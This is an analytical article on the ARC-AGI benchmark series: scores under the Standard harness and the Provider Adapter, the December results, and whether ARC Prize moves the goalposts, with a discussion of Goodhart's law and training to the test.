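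The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the adapter's advantage. With reasoning off, the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. How the adapter handles a long history probably accounts for most of that rise.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Each level's baseline includes only people who finished it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep wasting actions even after they could solve the games. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that understands a game usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

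ARC Prize also examined the notes Astra wrote for itself. In s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract, Astra invented a shorthand for the state of the game and its plans. One line is a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely.

### The results of December 4

On December 4, ARC Prize released its results for the year, the news site Paktechstan reported. GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter, became the first model to score 100%. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap between the two setups, scoring 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness.

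Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models have saturated ARC-AGI-3 in one setup, but it still shows differences between models that barely appear on the older puzzles.

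Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but no one won the $700,000 grand prize. Contest entries run offline, so they can't use the big commercial models. Tufa Labs' entry for the June milestone, which it also won, ran on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The team found that hand-made tools made it play worse. The 72.56% isn't comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, because contestants play the fully private games and may design their software specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which the official leaderboard forbids.

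### Whether the second setup is fairer

ARC Prize did relax a rule in the models' favour with the Provider Adapter. It had said that official scores would use no harness, and this harness raised the same model's best score on the same games by 37 points. The change followed a public complaint from the company that gained most from it at first. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness.

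But the old rule discarded models' private reasoning after each move, a disadvantage that human players never had. The prompt included a note that models' replies would carry over, but no warning that their reasoning would not. The adapter gives no hints about the games, and ARC Prize kept the same games, scoring and human baseline. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people playing for the first time.

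The Standard harness may not mainly measure what ARC Prize built the games to test. The three leading models of the autumn all scored above 97% when they kept their reasoning and history, so all three can learn these games. In the Standard harness, they scored between 49.8% and 81.2%. Much of that spread probably reflects how well each model works when it has to write down everything it needs to remember. That skill is useful for an agent on a long job, and the common interface makes companies' models easier to compare, because each company's adapter manages memory differently. But a low Standard score is no longer good evidence that a model can't work out an unfamiliar game.

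At launch, ARC Prize defined beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency on private games the system had not seen before. In September it wrote that Astra "clears this bar", but added that it was not calling the model AGI.

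## Does the bar move whenever models approach it?

The charge against ARC Prize is roughly this. ARC Prize presented ARC-AGI as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn whatever people can. After models reached the level it had set, ARC Prize released a new version on which models scored close to zero. It can therefore keep saying "AGI remains unsolved", the slogan on its home page in 2025, whatever models score, because it can always release another version.

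People mostly make this charge in online discussions. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a Push to Talk interview from after ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize president Gregory Kamradt estimated that about 40% of the response had been negative. He added that "it's rare that somebody serious is critical", which doesn't answer the argument. Hackett, a critic who examined the benchmark's design in detail, called the games "only a new costume for the same underlying logic" in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. Hackett's main complaint is that the prize rewards the wrong thing, whichever version it uses.

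"Moving the goalposts" can mean several things, some worse than others. Suppose a coach tells a runner, "You'll be fit when you can run 5 kilometres in 25 minutes", and the runner does it. If the coach then says the time doesn't count, the coach has withdrawn a criterion after the runner met it. If the coach accepts the result and moves on to 10 kilometres because the shorter run has become too easy, the coach has only replaced a saturated test. If the coach notices that the runner struggles on hills and from then on sets only hill races, the coach is choosing tasks because the runner fails them. That may be good training, but the new times will make the runner look slower than before. If the coach announces that fitness really means lifting weights, the coach has changed the definition.

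ARC Prize openly replaces saturated tests and looks for tasks that models fail. The charge is serious only if ARC Prize has also withdrawn a criterion or changed its definition, or has used low scores on hand-picked tasks to suggest that AI is further from human level than it is.

### The dates

If ARC Prize made new versions in response to success, it would have started work on each version after models did well on the previous one.

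| Event | Date | AI scores on the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Work on ARC-AGI-2 begins | 2022 | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) |
| ARC Prize says work on ARC-AGI-3 has begun | December 2024 | None (ARC-AGI-2 not yet released) |
| Release of ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 87.5% (unreleased o3), about 50% (best public model) |
| Preview of ARC-AGI-3 | July 2025 | 3% that spring (released o3) |
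| Launch of ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |

The release of ARC-AGI-2 fits the charge best. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and announced, "We're going to be raising the bar with a new version". He expected o3 to score perhaps less than 30% on the new version, while a smart person would still score over 95%.

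But Chollet also wrote that ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022, when models were far from passing ARC-AGI-1. The system that reached the bar wasn't on sale. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on the second version, reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting.

The dates for ARC-AGI-3 fit the charge less well. In the same December post, three months before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet mentioned that work had begun on a third version with a completely different format. ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved when the ARC-AGI-3 preview opened in July 2025. A forum post from that spring, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the released o3's score as 3.0%. Even in December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6% and the best system that added software around a model at 54%.

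The launch in March 2026 looks more suspicious, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field as of February. But ARC Prize had announced a 2026 launch during the preview, when nobody could have known about that score.

The dates show that ARC Prize didn't rush to invent the games in response to models solving the puzzles. But they are also compatible with always having the next test ready, which ARC Prize says is its policy.

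The contest is a better example of a moving target. In 2024, ARC Prize offered $600,000 for an efficient, open-source program that scored 85% on ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry reached 53.5%, but Chollet reported that many contest programs combined could score 81%. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched the contest to ARC-AGI-2 and kept the 85% threshold, which put the prize much further out of reach (ARC Prize, 2025). That year's winner scored 24%. For 2026, ARC Prize made the grand prize easier to win by guaranteeing it to the best team on ARC-AGI-2, because it was closing that part of the contest.

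### What passing was supposed to mean

ARC Prize's definition of intelligence has hardly changed. In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and in September 2026 ARC Prize still defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet also called ARC "a work in progress, not a definitive solution" and promised more tasks. He sketched something like ARC-AGI-3, too. He listed test-takers' inability to interact with a puzzle as a weakness, and suggested letting them ask for new examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. He also proposed training an AI on one game and measuring how much experience it needed to learn unfamiliar variants. This is good evidence that he didn't come up with interactive tests just to defeat the models of 2025.

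The founders did change their view of how much a pass would mean. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. When he and Knoop launched the prize in June 2024, they said a solution would "at a minimum" open up a new kind of programming, in which programs generalize perfectly and reliably. Six months later, after seeing o3's score, Chollet wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI" and that ARC Prize had said so dozens of times that year. In January 2025 he added on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed rather little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

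The founders hadn't promised that passing ARC-AGI-1 would mean AGI, so they aren't going back on their word. But they had predicted that a pass would bring broader abilities than it did. Chollet argues that o3 still lacked something basic. Even with the extra computing, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward. His explanation is plausible, but it also means that ARC-AGI-1 was a weaker test than its makers had believed.

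ARC Prize came closer to withdrawing a criterion with ARC-AGI-3. During the preview, it wrote on its *ARC-AGI-3* page that we can declare that AGI has arrived when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quoted another line from the same page: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the new score would allow a formal comparison of human and AI action efficiency, which they equated with learning efficiency. Taken literally, these statements imply that AGI arrived when Astra beat the human baseline, but ARC Prize does not claim this.

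ARC Prize can reasonably reply that its preview page put the point too broadly, since learning 55 small games efficiently isn't the same as learning everything efficiently. Before Astra's result, Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to make the games, told Push to Talk that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't mean AGI, but that people could be very confident AGI hadn't arrived as long as the benchmark remained unsolved.

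ARC Prize now says it made clear at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Those words are not in the April version of the technical report or in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), though someone may have said them at the launch event. The warning was public before Astra, but ARC Prize gave it much less prominence than the slogan.

ARC Prize was more generous about what counts as beating the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* requires human-level efficiency averaged across all private environments, meaning all 110 games in the two hidden sets. Astra's published result covers only half of them, and ARC Prize accepted it without requiring the rest.

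### Chollet's stopping rule

The founders' main answer to the charge is that the series has an end. In his December 2024 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". In a January 2025 foreword (ARC Prize, 2025), he and Knoop said that future versions would focus on shrinking this gap between people and AI towards zero. Two months later, ARC Prize made this idea its official definition, under which AGI has arrived when the organization can no longer find tasks that challenge AI.

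The technical report describes the "residual gap" as "definitionally a moving target". The gap consists of tasks that people learn easily and models can't learn, so it changes as models improve. Suppose people easily learn a hundred kinds of task and a model can't learn 20 of them. Once it has learned 15 of those, a useful test has to use the other five, and the goal is still to have none left.

The claim that we don't have AGI is falsifiable, as Kamradt says. He argues that because people can solve these problems and AI cannot, we don't have AGI. If AGI means the ability to learn anything people can, one such problem is enough to show that AI lacks it. But solving the problems wouldn't prove that an AI is AGI, and Astra can now solve them, at least when it can keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize now points out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules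 and definite goals. That's a good reason to doubt that Astra is AGI, but it isn't an example of something that people learn easily and Astra can't.

ARC Prize also judges for itself whether the rule has been met. It needed eleven game developers to build ARC-AGI-3, so failure to produce a fourth version could mean that the gap has closed or that ARC Prize has run out of money or ideas. If it does produce one, the result depends on what it counts as easy. ARC-AGI-2, like the games, counts as fully solvable because at least two people solved each task. In ARC Prize's figures from March 2025, the average person scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

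Measured against the average person, models had closed the gap on the puzzles before ARC-AGI-3 launched. Vahdati and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, both above the average person's score. ARC Prize could still point to tasks that some people solved and models didn't. But a rule about "regular humans" should probably use the average person, or at least specify in advance what share of people must succeed and how quickly.

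The rule may also be too strict. People fall for optical illusions and struggle to multiply large numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. An AI could likewise have a few odd weaknesses and still learn nearly everything else as well as people do. Under Chollet's rule, it would not count as AGI as long as even one of those weaknesses remained.

The next version will show whether ARC Prize still limits its tests to tasks that people find easy. In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses the improved version to improve itself further. A new test now would follow a saturated one, so its timing would fit the charge, but its content matters more. Most people have never made a scientific discovery or improved an AI system.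 The new tasks would belong in the series if they were small acts of invention that ordinary people could manage in an afternoon. If they required rare talent, a low AI score would no longer show that AI fails at things people find easy, and ARC Prize really would have moved the goalposts.

### What a score near zero shows

ARC Prize has said openly that, for ARC-AGI-2, it removed puzzles that programs had solved in the 2020 contest, studied where reasoning models go wrong, and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses. At release, systems without a reasoning step scored 0% on it, and an early version of o3 scored an estimated 4%.

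This kind of selection makes the starting score a poor guide to how far AI is from human level. In the example of the hundred kinds of task, the model scores 0% on a test made from the 20 it can't yet learn. After it has learned 15 of them, it scores 0% again on a test made from the remaining five, even though the gap has shrunk by three quarters. Someone who sees only the headlines would conclude that AI keeps going back to where it started.

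The problem is probably smaller for ARC-AGI-3. The technical report mentions using early AI tests to vet the design, but it doesn't mention discarding games because a language model had solved them. But ARC Prize was looking for a format that is "easy for humans, hard for AI", so it planned for a low first score.

How long each version lasts is better evidence of the distance between the bar and current models. ARC-AGI-1 held out for about five years before o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 4% to 84.6% in eleven months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six. If ARC Prize could always keep the bar out of reach, these periods shouldn't be getting shorter. They don't measure the gap directly, since companies now spend far more on AI and give ARC-AGI more attention than they did in 2019. But they are the best sign in the series' own record that tasks of this kind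 are getting harder to find.

### When the measure becomes the target

Hackett's objection would apply even if ARC Prize had never changed a puzzle. It relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. A hospital rewarded for short stays, for example, may start sending patients home too early.

Hackett argues that nobody can measure intelligence directly, so a test can only measure something that correlates with it. IQ tests work for people because people aren't built to pass them, but ARC Prize pays people to build systems that pass its test. The 2024 winners trained a language model on many artificial puzzles, then on variants of each test puzzle before it answered. The 2025 winners built on that method with more and better artificial puzzles. Hackett concludes that the 2025 system was almost certainly less efficient, and so probably less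 intelligent by Chollet's definition.

That last step is doubtful. Chollet's definition weighs experience against skill and difficulty, and the newer system scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the 2024 team's updated entry scored 16.5%. A system that trained more and scored higher could rate higher or lower under that definition. But the example does show contestants training for the test, as Goodhart's law predicts, since a human solver doesn't need thousands of practice puzzles.

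Hackett is less convincing in attributing o3's 87.5% score to brute force. That score cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles, but o3 had already reached 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $27 per puzzle. The other 1,018 attempts at each puzzle added less than 12 points. Most of the score came from a better model, though OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

If developers can guess what a test contains, they can prepare for it without making anything intelligent, but if they can't, they have nothing to build towards and the prize no longer guides research. Hackett doubts that a test can avoid both problems. But how much developers can guess is a matter of degree, and Hackett's own advice for the puzzles was to add undisclosed types of task instead of more complicated versions of familiar ones. ARC Prize did much the same with the hidden games, most of whose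 mechanics don't appear in the public ones. Hackett still rejects them because a trained system pursues goals that people gave it. That is an argument against calling any such system intelligent, but it gives no reason to doubt that the games measure how quickly a system learns.

ARC Prize argues that a series of tests is the remedy. It describes its method as a loop of publishing a test, watching how AI progresses, finding what is still missing and publishing a better test. Developers may practise for each version, but the first scores on the next one show how much of that skill carries over.

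Vahdati and colleagues found that the first scores on ARC-AGI-2 were between a third and a half of those on ARC-AGI-1, across very different kinds of system. But ARC Prize had made the new puzzles harder and aimed them at the weaknesses of AI, so scores would have dropped even if nobody had practised for the old ones. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of the new design, ARC Prize would need fresh puzzles of the old difficulty, written without looking at what models get wrong.

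The same check would help with Astra. Kamradt says that ARC Prize always asks companies whether and how they have trained on ARC, but it has to rely on their answers. After a model's release, ARC Prize's studio could make another dozen games to the ARC-AGI-3 rules. If the model did as well on those, leaked games would not explain its score, though it could still have trained on similar games.
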